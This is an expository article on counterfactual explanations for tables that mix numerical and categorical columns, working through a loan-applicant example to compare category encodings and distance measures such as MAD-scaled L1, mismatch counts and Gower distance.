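# Counterfactual explanations for tables that mix numerical and categorical variables

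## What a counterfactual explanation is and what a table contains

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different decision from the model, shown next to the original. The technique belongs to explainable machine learning, which is research on explaining the output of models too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. It works for any kind of input, but decisions about individuals in credit, hiring or medicine mostly use tables, where each row describes one person and each column records one fact about that person. Some columns hold quantities, such as income, and others hold categories, such as whether the person rents or owns a home. Categories have no halfway points between them and often no natural order.

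Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its present form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have agreed if they had earned £45,000. This explanation can help the person understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. In a February 2025 case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that just handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data "would have led to a different result".

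### The definition

Write x for the query row, that is, the record whose decision needs explaining, and x′ for a changed version of it. The model f turns any row into a decision and stays fixed throughout. The decision the person hoped for is c. A distance function d takes two rows and returns a number, which is zero when the rows agree and grows as they differ more. In this notation, the closest counterfactual is the row x′ that solves a constrained problem, which Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, states as follows:

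minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = c

The counterfactual x′ is the row nearest to the query row x among all the rows that would get the desired decision. The explanation lists the columns in which x and x′ differ, with the old and new value for each.

Many models compute a score and compare it with a threshold. For these models, the constraint is an inequality that requires the score of x′ to lie on the desired side of the threshold. An equality would be too strict because, as Russell points out, changing a category can move a row across the boundary even when no category puts it exactly on the boundary. For models that predict a number, such as a price, a desired interval replaces c.

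The formula does not model causes. Wachter and colleagues' definition holds every other column constant, so it describes how the model would respond to a different row, regardless of what would happen if the person tried to make those changes. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions an applicant might ask: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. Minimising d answers the first question, but answering the second also requires a causal model of how the columns affect each other. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to raise both salary and savings, which overlooks that savings depend on salary.

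The formula also does not specify the distance d. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophy, where people have long disputed how to measure closeness between worlds, and they chose not to settle the dispute. They proposed one distance as a sensible first choice, along with a gradient search to find x′, and expected others to adapt the distance to each case.

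### The kinds of column

A numerical variable is a column whose values are quantities. *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues, 2018) divides these into real-valued data, which can fall anywhere on the number line, positive real-valued data, and counts, which take only whole numbers. Subtraction makes sense for all of them. An income of 54 is 14 more than an income of 40, and someone with three earlier loans has had two more than someone with one. Only with counts can the midpoint between two values be invalid, since a person can't have had two and a half loans.

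Ordinal variables have ordered values without fixed spacing. In an education column, for example, a master's degree ranks above a bachelor's degree, which ranks above a school certificate, but the two steps may not be equally large. We can therefore compare ordinal values only by their order.

A nominal variable is a categorical column whose values have no order, such as housing status or blood type, so two values can only be the same or different. Statisticians usually reserve "nominal" for unordered categories, but Nazabal and colleagues use it as a heading for both ordered and unordered ones. Order doesn't matter in a binary column, because each value can change only to the other.

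Real tables often mix numerical and categorical columns. The datasets that researchers use to compare methods include Adult, a table for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and a credit default table. Adult has four numerical and eight categorical columns, and the credit default table has fourteen numerical and nine categorical (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026, *FlowCF*).

A single column can mix numbers and categories. A credit table published by the scoring company FICO has a column for the months since a person's most recent delinquency, or missed payment. Each entry is either a number of months or one of three codes, which Russell lists: −7 when the condition does not apply, for example because there were no delinquencies, −8 when there are no usable records, and −9 when there is no credit bureau record at all. A change from 7 to 8 adds one month, but a change from −7 to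 −8 replaces one category with another. A program that treats the codes as ordinary numbers will place a person with no delinquencies ten units below a person whose last one was three months ago, in the direction of more recent missed payments, even though the code stands for the cleaner history.

A code can also look like an ordinary number. Mueller, Gruber and Fok (2026), in *Cascaded Flow Matching for Heterogeneous Tabular Data with Mixed-Type Features*, point out that zero working hours in an economic survey may indicate unemployment, and that a drug dose of zero may mean the patient had no treatment. The column then has many people at exactly zero and a smooth spread of values elsewhere, and going from zero hours to one changes a person's status as well as the number of hours. An empty cell can also be informative, for instance when a patient is reluctant to disclose something.

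A column's type depends partly on who prepares the table. Russell treats the columns of the FICO data as mixtures of quantities and codes. *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), classes the same data as purely numerical. A version in *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) has the same 10,459 rows but no numerical columns, only six categorical and four binary ones. The search for the nearest counterfactual therefore covers a different space in each case.

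### The loan applicant

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. An applicant has an income of 40 (thousand a year), rents a home and holds a bachelor's degree. The bank computes

score = 0.05 × income + housing + 0.5 × education level − 3.2

and approves the loan at 0 or above. Housing adds 0 for renting, 0.4 for living with family and 1.0 for owning. Education level is 0 for school, 1 for a bachelor's degree and 2 for a master's degree. The applicant's score is 2.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 3.2 = −0.7, and the bank refuses.

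Income is a numerical variable, housing is nominal and education is ordinal. The bank's rule awards 0, 0.4 or 1.0 points depending on housing status, but these points do not turn housing into a scale. The rule also awards 0.5 points for each step of education. The bank chose this value, so the equal points do not show that the two steps are equally long.

With income held at 40, nine combinations of housing and education are possible, and these are their scores:

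| | School | Bachelor's | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | −1.2 | −0.7 (the applicant) | −0.2 |
| Lives with family | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Owns | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A master's degree alone fails, with a score of −0.2. Owning a home is enough by itself, at 0.3, and so is a master's degree combined with living with family, at 0.2. Owning a home and having a master's degree also passes, but the degree is unnecessary. If housing and education stay the same, income has to rise to 54, which brings the score to exactly 0. A smaller raise is enough if the applicant also changes housing or education. Income then has to reach 46 if they live with family, or 44 if they have a master's degree.

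### Six properties

So a single refusal has several counterfactual explanations, and Furman and colleagues note that each may satisfy a different subset of the properties that make an explanation useful. Six of these properties matter most for tables.

A search's numerical output is coherent if it decodes to exactly one legal value in every column. Most models cannot take a word such as "rents" as input, so programs commonly replace a category with a list of zeros with a single 1 at its position, known as one-hot encoding, and then search among lists of numbers. Suppose a search moves the applicant's housing from (1, 0, 0), for renting, to (0.3, 0, 0.7), which is three tenths renting and seven tenths owning. The formula gives 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.5 − 3.2 = 0, an approval, for a housing status that no applicant can have. Russell calls such results "nonsense states". Panagiotou and Ntoutsi make the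 same point about methods that move in a straight line from one row to another, since a blend of two one-hot lists is not a valid category.

A counterfactual is valid if its decoded row gets the desired decision. The blended row above gets that decision as a list of numbers, but it isn't valid because it can't be decoded into a row. A coherent row can also be invalid, as when an applicant rents, earns 40 and has a master's degree, and the bank still refuses.

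Sparsity is how few of the original columns change. Moving from renting to owning alters two entries of the one-hot list, but it changes only one column, and a person reading the explanation will see one change. An explanation that changes only income, to 54, is therefore sparser than one that requires a master's degree and a move to the family home. Most researchers want sparse explanations because people find them easier to understand, although Karimi and colleagues note that this preference is not universal.

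A row is plausible if it could occur in the population the data describe. If the bank's table also had a column for age, a row describing a nineteen-year-old with a master's degree would be coherent and might well be valid, but the data would contain hardly anyone like that.

A counterfactual is actionable if this particular person could make the change. Actionability is easy to confuse with plausibility, and Karimi and colleagues distinguish the two with the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student whom the United States denies a visa for a conference. Students with a similar academic record and a different birthplace do get visas, so the counterfactual row is plausible, but the student cannot change their birthplace. A counterfactual can also be actionable but implausible, as when a person takes a series of feasible steps and ends up with a profile so unusual that the model cannot classify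 it with confidence.

Whether a change is actionable depends on the person as well as the column. Nobody can change their birthplace, but Budde and colleagues argue that even income, which most methods allow to vary, should not count as changeable for everyone. They give each person an individual set of possible actions, a subset of those open to people in general. For example, an applicant on a fixed public pay scale cannot raise their income to 54 by asking for more pay, and an applicant whose parents live abroad cannot move in with them.

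None of these properties guarantees the next. Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022) show this in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* by adding the properties one at a time. They took one person from the German Credit dataset, which describes people in twenty columns and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. When they required only a close, valid and coherent row, their program changed several columns and set the credit amount to a negative number. They then added a penalty for each changed column, followed by rules about which changes were actionable. One of the resulting explanations changed only the person's age, which they judged unlikely to describe a realistic person given the other columns. Requiring the row to lie near the data gave more sensible combinations but took more changes.

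Papers do not use the names of these properties consistently. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) groups actionability and causal consistency as "feasibility", which it keeps separate from plausibility. The 2023 paper *counterfactuals*, on a software package of that name, places the rule that age cannot be negative under actionability, whereas Karimi and colleagues would count it under plausibility. "Plausibility" scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

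Proximity is how small the changes are in total. Sabu and colleagues measure it by adding up the sizes of all the changes, whereas they measure sparsity by counting the columns that change. A breast cancer example in *Counterfactual Maps* shows that two counterfactuals can be equally close but differ in sparsity. Its nine columns are all ordinal grades, and distance is the total number of grades moved. Two methods each found a valid row by moving a total of 8 grades, but one changed five columns and the other changed four. Another method moved a single column by five grades, which was sparser and closer but did not change the model's decision.

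That last row illustrates a conflict between proximity and validity that *counterfactuals* also describes. A row close to the original tends to get a similar prediction. The same paper observes that sparse explanations also tend to be close, since changing few variables usually changes the row only a little. I would be more hesitant to rely on that for tables with categories.

 Buying a home changes one column, and for most tenants it is a very large step.

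The applicant's three routes to approval raise the same difficulty. The bank's formula alone cannot determine which of the three rows is closest to the applicant's original row. Reaching an income of 54 or owning a home changes one column, while earning a master's degree and moving to the family home changes two. In the formula, owning instead of renting adds as much to the score as another 20 thousand of income, but the bank's weights don't measure how far a tenant is from owning a home, or how that compares with two years of study.

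## How categories are encoded as numbers

Most classifiers do arithmetic on their inputs, so the applicant's row (40, rents, bachelor's) has to be converted to numbers before the bank's model can score it or a program can search for a counterfactual. An encoding is the rule that assigns those numbers. A search for the nearest row will use whatever order and distances the encoding supplies, even for a nominal column such as housing.

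### One entry per category

One-hot encoding turns each category in a column with k possible categories into a list of k numbers, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For housing, renting is (1, 0, 0), living with family is (0, 1, 0) and owning is (0, 0, 1). The codes don't rank the categories, and all the categories are equally far apart because any two codes differ in exactly two entries. The distance between them is 2 if we add up the absolute differences, or √2 in a straight line.

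Equal distances between categories suit housing, but they lose information about education. Sumiya and Shouno (2024), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data*, object that a jump from high school to a PhD counts as no bigger a change than going from high school to college. Equal distances can also lose information about nominal columns. *CardiCat* (2025), a paper on generating tables whose columns have very many categories, points out that one-hot codes don't show when some values of a column are more alike than others.

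Programs usually decode a blend of categories by taking its largest entry, so (0.3, 0, 0.7) becomes owning, while (0.5, 0, 0.5) needs a rule for ties. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi treat the entries as probabilities and choose the most probable category at the end. Under that reading, (0.3, 0, 0.7) means that owning has a probability of 0.7.

Dummy encoding drops one of the k entries, since the others already determine it. If the bank drops the entry for renting, a renter has (0, 0), someone living with family has (1, 0) and an owner has (0, 1). The list (1, 1) is illegal. The categories still have no order, but the distances between them are no longer equal. If distance is the sum of the differences between entries, renting is 1 away from each of the other two categories, and those two are 2 away from each other. If the bank had dropped the entry for living with family instead, renting and owning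 would be 2 apart. The codes record the same information whichever entry is dropped, but the choice can change which counterfactual is nearest unless the distance function corrects for it. The counterfactual library documented in JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Categorical Features* accepts either form, and its search alters the encoded entries directly.

### One number per category

Ordinal encoding replaces each category with an integer. Education, for example, can be encoded as 0 for school, 1 for a bachelor's degree and 2 for a master's. This keeps the categories in order but makes the two steps equal. A value of 1.4 lies between a bachelor's and a master's, and a program can round it to the nearer one.

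For housing, even the order is arbitrary. Software often numbers categories alphabetically, which gives "lives with family" 0, "owns" 1 and "rents" 2. A search that moves gradually from renting to living with family therefore passes through owning. If the bank's clerks had typed "own", "rent" and "with family", renting would be in the middle. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) describes this as an artificial order. The order also limits what a model can learn. The bank's rule gives 0.4, 1.0 and 0 points to the codes 0, 1 and 2. A linear model can't reproduce this because it multiplies the code by a single weight, so its points can only rise or only fall as the code increases.

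Integers can label unordered categories without imposing an order on them, as long as they are used only as names. *PAR* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, uses them this way. A program treats the categories as ordered when it subtracts or averages the codes, or tests whether one is below a threshold.

Thermometer encoding represents an ordered column with one bit for each step between levels, and the bits turn on in order. The first bit for education records whether the person has at least a bachelor's degree, and the second whether they have at least a master's, so the three levels are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sum of the absolute differences between two codes is the number of steps between their levels, as with integers, but a linear model can give each step its own weight. The extra bit also creates an illegal code, (0, 1), for someone who has reached the higher level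 but not the lower one. A list such as (1, 0.5) lies between a bachelor's and a master's degree. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use one-hot codes for nominal columns and thermometer codes for ordinal ones, and their search must return a legal code for each. In their version of the Adult data, 12 columns become 51.

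Frequency encoding replaces a category with its share of the rows. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants rent, 20% live with family and 30% own. The codes are then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which order the categories by how common they are. Decoding to the nearest code works unless two categories are equally common and so share a code. In a column that has a real order, how common a category is also doesn't indicate its place in that order. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) compares two ways of placing the education levels in the Adult dataset on a line. Frequencies didn't capture how the levels relate to each other, while distances inferred from the rest of the table put them in a sensible order.

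Target encoding replaces each category with its mean outcome. If 40% of renters, 55% of people living with family and 80% of owners in the bank's records repaid their loans, the codes are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. A value of 0.6 decodes to living with family, the category with the nearest code. The outcome determines both the order and the spacing, so for a renter, moving in with family is a step of 0.15 and buying a home is a step of 0.40. But repayment rates don't measure how hard it is to move house. If renters repaid as often as owners, the distance between renting and owning would be zero.

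The averages are also unreliable for rare categories, as Sumiya and Shouno acknowledge, and they can leak the outcomes the model is meant to predict. To limit this leakage, Sumiya and Shouno compute each training row's code from other parts of the training data, so one category can have slightly different codes in different rows. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of including the test rows in the averages. Across 1,208 datasets with categorical columns, AUC rose by an average of 0.021. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. Fitting integer codes on all the rows had almost no effect, because those codes contain no outcomes.

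A neural network can also learn the codes. In a learned embedding, each category starts as a point with a few arbitrary coordinates, and training adjusts the points along with the rest of the network. Suppose renting ends up at (0.2, 0.9), living with family at (0.3, 0.7) and owning at (0.8, 0.1). The first two are close because treating them alike helped the network with its task. The point halfway between renting and owning is (0.5, 0.5), and its nearest category is living with family. Converting a point back to a category requires either picking the nearest category, as here, or training a second component, such as the decoding layer in *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023).

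With these made-up figures, the category closest to renting depends on the scheme:

| Scheme | Rents | Lives with family | Owns | Nearest to renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | tie |
| Dummy, renting dropped | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | tie |
| Ordinal, alphabetical | 2 | 0 | 1 | owning |
| Frequency | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | owning |
| Target | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 | living with family |
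| Embedding | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.1) | living with family |

### Why a line has room for only two

With three or more categories, a better choice of numbers cannot remove the problem. When three categories are placed on a line, one is always between the other two, so the outer two are farther from each other than from the middle one. Placing three categories at equal distances takes two dimensions, where they form an equilateral triangle. Four categories take three dimensions, where they form a regular tetrahedron.

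In general, k equally distant points need k − 1 dimensions. To see why, put one category at the origin and set the common distance to 1. The other k − 1 codes are then arrows of length 1 whose tips are also 1 apart. For two such arrows u and v,

1 = |u − v|² = 1 + 1 − 2u·v, so u·v = ½.

If we multiply the arrows by any weights c₁, c₂ and so on and add them up, the squared length of the sum is ½Σcᵢ² + ½(Σcᵢ)², which is zero only if every weight is zero. No arrow is therefore a combination of the others, so the k − 1 arrows need k − 1 dimensions. This holds for straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by adding up the differences along each axis, four points in a plane can be equally distant from each other, but on a line the limit is still two.

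One-hot encoding keeps the distances equal by giving each category its own dimension. The codes for the three housing categories are the corners of a triangle in three-dimensional space, and no other point in that space represents a category. Even if a search allows only zeros and ones, five of the eight possible lists are invalid. With ten categories, 1,014 of the 1,024 lists are invalid. Single-number schemes avoid most of this problem because any number can be rounded to some category, but they impose a false order. An embedding usually has fewer than the k − 1 dimensions needed to keep k categories equally far apart, and training determines which ones end up close together.

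### The classifier's encoding and the search's encoding

The bank chooses one encoding when it trains its classifier. A program that explains the classifier's decisions can search in a different encoding if it converts each candidate before passing it to the classifier. In Seldon's *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables*, a software tutorial on the Adult data, the classifier takes one-hot codes, but the search represents each category as a number. Education levels run from high school dropout to doctorate, so the nearest changes for someone with a bachelor's degree are a master's or an associate's degree.

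A drawback of this arrangement is that many positions on the line translate to the same one-hot code, so the classifier's output stays constant as the search moves among them, then jumps when the decoded category changes. The search also calculates closeness from its own numbers, so its distances may differ from those between the classifier's inputs.

A mismatch is harder to notice when the classifier and the counterfactual method nominally use the same codes. A classifier that takes integers will accept 1.5 without an error, even though it was trained only on whole numbers in that column. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, train their classifiers on integer codes for categories and then search for the boundary between the two decisions. They draw pairs of correctly classified rows, one from each class, and repeatedly halve the line between them to find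 the point where the decision changes. They leave the category codes at that point as fractions.

A second person has a bachelor's degree, like the applicant, but lives with family and earns 60. The bank approves this person with a score of 0.7. With alphabetical codes, the line from the applicant to the second person runs from housing 2 (renting) to housing 0 (living with family) as income rises from 40 to 60. At the midpoint the housing code is 1, which means owning, although neither person owns a home. If the classifier matches the bank's points at the three codes and joins them with straight lines, its decision flips at an income of about 44.7 and a housing code of about 1.53. Rounding that code to 2 gives a coherent row for a renter with an income of 44.7 and a bachelor's degree, but the bank would refuse this person, whose score is −0.47.

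Sin and Toutounchian mostly avoid such rows by discarding boundary points whose categories differ from the query row's. A point between a renter and someone in the family home has a fractional housing code, so it can match only by coincidence. Almost all the remaining points must come from pairs of rows that share the query row's categories, and the explanations change only quantities. If no points remain, the program keeps the categories fixed and moves each quantity by at most 20% towards the boundary, even if the result doesn't cross it.

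That matters for their results on mixed tables, where they did not let any method change a category. On Adult with a random forest, their average distance was 2.102, compared with 2.190 for the best of three methods from DiCE, a widely used counterfactual package. This is the remaining distance from the returned row to the boundary, so a lower figure doesn't mean that the decision changed. The results also provide no evidence about changes of category.

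Karimi, Barthe and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested two older methods on 500 rejected rows from each of three datasets. Feature Tweaking, a method for decision trees, treats every column as a real number, and it never returned a row with legal types and ranges. After they changed it to move its candidates to legal values, it succeeded for 68% to 100% of rows on the Credit and COMPAS data, but for none on Adult. Actionable Recourse, a method for linear models, searches one-hot codes without requiring exactly one category per column. After they rounded its output, it succeeded for at most 18% of rows on Adult and 100% on the other two datasets. The nominal columns in their Credit data all have two values, whereas Adult has columns with many categories, such as occupation and native country. The results are consistent with columns with many categories being the obstacle, although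 the datasets also differ in other ways.

### A column that is a number or a code

The FICO data have 23 columns describing homeowners with a home equity line of credit, and the task is to predict whether someone will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. These data need a mixture of schemes because the column for months since the most recent delinquency contains both counts and the categorical codes −7, −8 and −9.

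When a column holds both counts of months and codes such as −7 and −8, a linear model that uses the column unchanged multiplies both by the same weight, so changing a code from −7 to −8 has the same effect as reducing a count by one month.

Russell uses one numerical entry plus an indicator for each code, a remedy common among applied statisticians. The numerical entry holds a fixed filler value F whenever a code applies.

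| Record | Months | Is −7 | Is −8 | Is −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment 7 months ago | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed a payment 8 months ago | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condition not met (−7) | F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No usable records (−8) | F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No bureau record (−9) | F | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving from 7 to 8 now changes the numerical entry by one month, while moving from −7 to −8 does not change that entry but switches two indicators, each with its own weight in the model. Russell reports that linear classifiers perform substantially better with this encoding than with the original data.

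The encoding expands the table from 23 columns to 56, adding the 33 columns that eleven columns with three codes each would need. Each such column would have four possibilities, a number or one of the three codes, which fits Russell's estimate that searching every combination of codes would take 4¹¹ runs, or about four million.

The filler F is usually 0, but its value affects distances. With F = 0, changing to code −7 moves the numerical entry by 80 for someone whose last missed payment was 80 months ago, but by only 3 for someone who missed one 3 months ago. Russell therefore resets F for each explanation and adjusts the model's constant term to compensate. If the query row contains a number, F equals that number, so changing to a code adds no distance in the numerical entry. If the row contains a code, F is the column's median, so a change to a number starts from a typical value.

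The indicators also allow new contradictions, such as (7, 1, 0, 0), which describes a person who missed a payment seven months ago but has no delinquencies. Russell excludes these lists with a set of constraints called the mixed polytope. Some of the resulting explanations are very useful. One changes only the external risk estimate, from −9 (the code for a missing record) to 72, so the person learns that the missing record caused the bad score. Others replace a real figure with −9. Those rows are coherent, but few borrowers could arrange to have no bureau record.

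*Counterfactual Maps* uses a version of the data with no numerical columns, encoded as 23 one-hot entries. A search over these entries can't add just one month to a value.

### Experiments that change the encoding

No counterfactual experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the category encoding while holding the data fixed. The closest experiment is from 2024, when Sumiya and Shouno compared one-hot and target encoding on three datasets. They trained a classifier and their generator, FastDCFlow, separately for each encoding, then produced 1,000 counterfactuals for each of 500 test rows that the classifier had scored below 0.5. The last two columns give the mean predicted probability of the desired outcome, with the standard deviation across rows.

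| Dataset | Original columns | Entries, one-hot / target | After, one-hot | After, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | 30 / 8 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| Bank | 16 | 52 / 16 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| Churn | 19 | 47 / 19 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.16 |

The starting probabilities were between 0.11 and 0.16 in every case. Sumiya and Shouno prefer target encoding. They think the spread was narrow under one-hot encoding because it penalizes every category change equally, leading the generator to produce much the same counterfactuals whatever the input.

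Sumiya and Shouno count a counterfactual as valid if it raises the predicted probability at all. Their results look less favourable under the usual definition, which requires the counterfactual to cross the decision threshold, because the average predicted probability on Churn is still below 0.5 with target encoding. One-hot encoding was better at changing decisions, while target encoding gave more varied results.

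The design can't isolate the effect of the search's encoding either, because the classifier changed along with it. Sumiya and Shouno checked that the two classifiers performed similarly, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar counterfactuals. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept the representation of the inputs fixed and changed only the classifier on top of it. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the counterfactuals changed.

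*CounterFlowNet* (2026) varies the encoding of numerical columns by dividing those in the Adult dataset into different numbers of bins. Finer bins gave more plausible counterfactuals, but these were farther from the query and changed more columns because small adjustments added up. Benchmarks do not test the encoding of categories in this way. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses one-hot encoding throughout. Furman and colleagues encode categories as each method requires, so a difference between two methods may partly be a difference between encodings.

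Researchers have run controlled comparisons of encodings for other tasks. *C²TC* (2026) condenses a large table into a small one for training. On one dataset, a model trained on the small table reached 67.7% accuracy with integer codes, 74.4% with compressed one-hot encoding, 78.8% with target encoding and 81.5% with the paper's own hybrid. *TabRep* (2025) tested several encodings, including one-hot and learned embeddings, in the same kind of table generator, and its own representation produced the best data. These results show that the choice of encoding affects programs that learn from tables, but not which encoding would give an applicant better advice.

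The closest evidence about explanations concerns SHAP and LIME, which score how much each column contributed to a decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced numerical values with bins and retrained the model. AUC changed by at most 0.004, but for most rows the contribution scores changed by more than the explanation method's own random variation. LIME also bins numerical values by default, so its explanations can depend on an encoding that the model's builders never chose.

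## Distance between rows that mix quantities and categories

A search for the nearest counterfactual has to compare changes of different kinds, such as earning 14 thousand more and moving from a rented home to an owned one. For quantities, the most familiar distance is the one that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the L1 distance divided by the MAD. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes across columns. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of a column's values from their median, and dividing by it puts the columns on one scale:

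d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five past applicants earned 25, 32, 40, 50 and 125 thousand. Their median income is 40, and their distances from it are 15, 8, 0, 10 and 85. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. For the applicant who has to go from 40 to 54, the scaled distance is therefore 14/10 = 1.4.

The units cancel, so the distance is the same whether income is recorded in thousands or in single units. A change of a given size adds less distance in a column where people differ widely than in one where they are nearly all alike. One extreme value has little influence on the MAD, which would still be 10 if the top earner made 1,025 thousand instead of 125 thousand.

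L1 distance also favours explanations that change few columns. Suppose the bank added 0.02 points for every thousand in savings, and savings had a MAD of 20. One unit of distance would then add 0.5 points through income or 0.4 points through savings. The applicant is 0.7 points short, so the closest explanation changes income alone, at a distance of 1.4. Changing savings alone would give a distance of 1.75, and any mixture would fall in between. If the distance squared each change before adding, the closest explanation would raise income by about 8.5 thousand and savings by about 13.7 thousand, because squaring makes one large change add more distance than two moderate ones. L1 distance only tends to favour fewer changes, however. When Russell listed explanations for borrowers in the FICO data in order of weighted L1 distance, the number of changed columns went up and down along the list.

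### Why the MAD fails for indicators

One-hot encoding gives each housing category its own column of zeros and ones. If 30% of past applicants own their homes, the "owns" column contains 0 for the other 70%. Its median is 0, and most of its values equal that median, so the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This happens with every indicator column unless zeros and ones are equally common, in which case, as Russell notes, the MAD is ill-defined, though zero is still one possible value. A numerical column can also have a MAD of zero, as the number of missed payments does if more than half of the applicants have never missed one.

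For an indicator, Russell replaces the MAD with the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The standard deviation for a category with share p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.458 for owning. The constant should make standard deviations comparable with the MADs of the numerical columns, but the paper gives it as "Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 1.48", which is inconsistent. Φ⁻¹(3/4), the upper quartile of the standard normal distribution, is about 0.67, and 1.48 is its reciprocal.

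Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.67 standard deviations of its median, so its MAD is 0.67 standard deviations. Multiplying a standard deviation by 0.67 therefore gives the equivalent MAD, and multiplying by 1.48 does the reverse. The distance from renter to owner is 1/(0.67 × 0.458), or about 3.2, with 0.67 and about 1.5 with 1.48. Our applicant's raise is the nearer explanation in both cases, since its distance is 1.4. But a renter with a bachelor's degree who earns 34 thousand needs either to earn 20 thousand more, a distance of 2.0, or to own a home. Using 1.48 instead of 0.67 changes this renter's nearest explanation from the raise to the home purchase.

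Under either constant, moving into a rare category adds a large distance. With 0.67, the move adds about 3 if the category covers half the population and about 15 if it covers 1%.

### Counting mismatches

A simpler measure, called mismatch, overlap or Hamming distance, is 0 if two rows have the same category and 1 if they differ, regardless of how common the categories are. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to count mismatches for categories and divide differences in quantities by the MAD. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi also use mismatches for categories, with L1 distance for quantities, when they pair training rows with neighbours that have the desired outcome.

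With this measure, buying a home is a distance of 1 and the raise is a distance of 1.4, so the nearest explanation is to own a home. If a program instead applies L1 to the one-hot codes, any two categories are 2 apart, so buying a home is a distance of 2 and the nearest explanation for the same applicant and bank is to earn 54 thousand.

The authors of DiCE, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, take a separate average for each type of column:

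numerical distance = (1/n) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, over the n numerical columns

categorical distance = (1/m) × (number of categorical columns that differ), where m is the number of categorical columns

They report the two averages separately when they evaluate explanations, but choosing a single nearest row requires combining them. Adding them makes the distance contributed by a change depend on how many columns of its type the table has. The German Credit data have five numerical and fifteen categorical columns, so moving one quantity by one MAD would add as much distance as changing three categories. Adding another categorical column, even one the model ignores, would reduce the distance added by every change of category.

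Gower distance, which dates from 1971, divides each change in a quantity by the column's range, the gap between its largest and smallest values:

G(x, x′) = Σₖ wₖdₖ / Σₖ wₖ

For a quantity, dₖ is |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ. For a category, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. The column's weight is wₖ. With every weight set to 1, as in *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024), G is the average of dₖ over all columns. Incomes in the example run from 25 to 125 thousand, a range of 100. The raise gives a distance of 0.14/3 = 0.047 and the purchase gives 1/3 = 0.333, so the nearest explanation is again to earn more. The range is sensitive to outliers. If the top earner made 1,025 thousand, the distance for the same raise would be a tenth as large.

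Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, define a close relative for classifying rows by their nearest neighbours. It uses the same dₖ but adds their squares and takes the square root. The heterogeneous Manhattan-overlap metric adds the dₖ without squaring. With equal weights it ranks rows exactly as Gower distance does, since the two differ only in the division by the number of columns. Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, a visual tool for exploring counterfactuals, use a weighted version in which a change in a quantity costs

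|xₖ − x′ₖ| / ((1 + MADₖ) × rangeₖ)

The added 1 prevents division by zero but also makes the result depend on units. With income in thousands, the raise adds 14/(11 × 100), or about 0.013, to the distance. With income in single units, it adds about 0.000014, because the MAD is 10,000. Scaling the column to run from 0 to 1 before computing the MAD would remove this dependence on units.

The next table applies these distances to three routes to approval, treating education as an ordinary category. The last column gives the change in income that adds as much distance as one change of category.

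| Distance | Earn 54 | Own a home | Live with family and have a master's | Nearest | Income change equal to one category change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD plus mismatches | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | owning | 10 thousand |
| MAD plus L1 on one-hot codes | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | income | 20 thousand |
| DiCE's two averages, added | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 | owning | 5 thousand |
| Gower | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.667 | income | 100 thousand |
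| Manhattan-overlap | 0.14 | 1 | 2 | income | 100 thousand |
| Version in Cheng and colleagues | 0.013 | 1 | 2 | income | 1.1 million |

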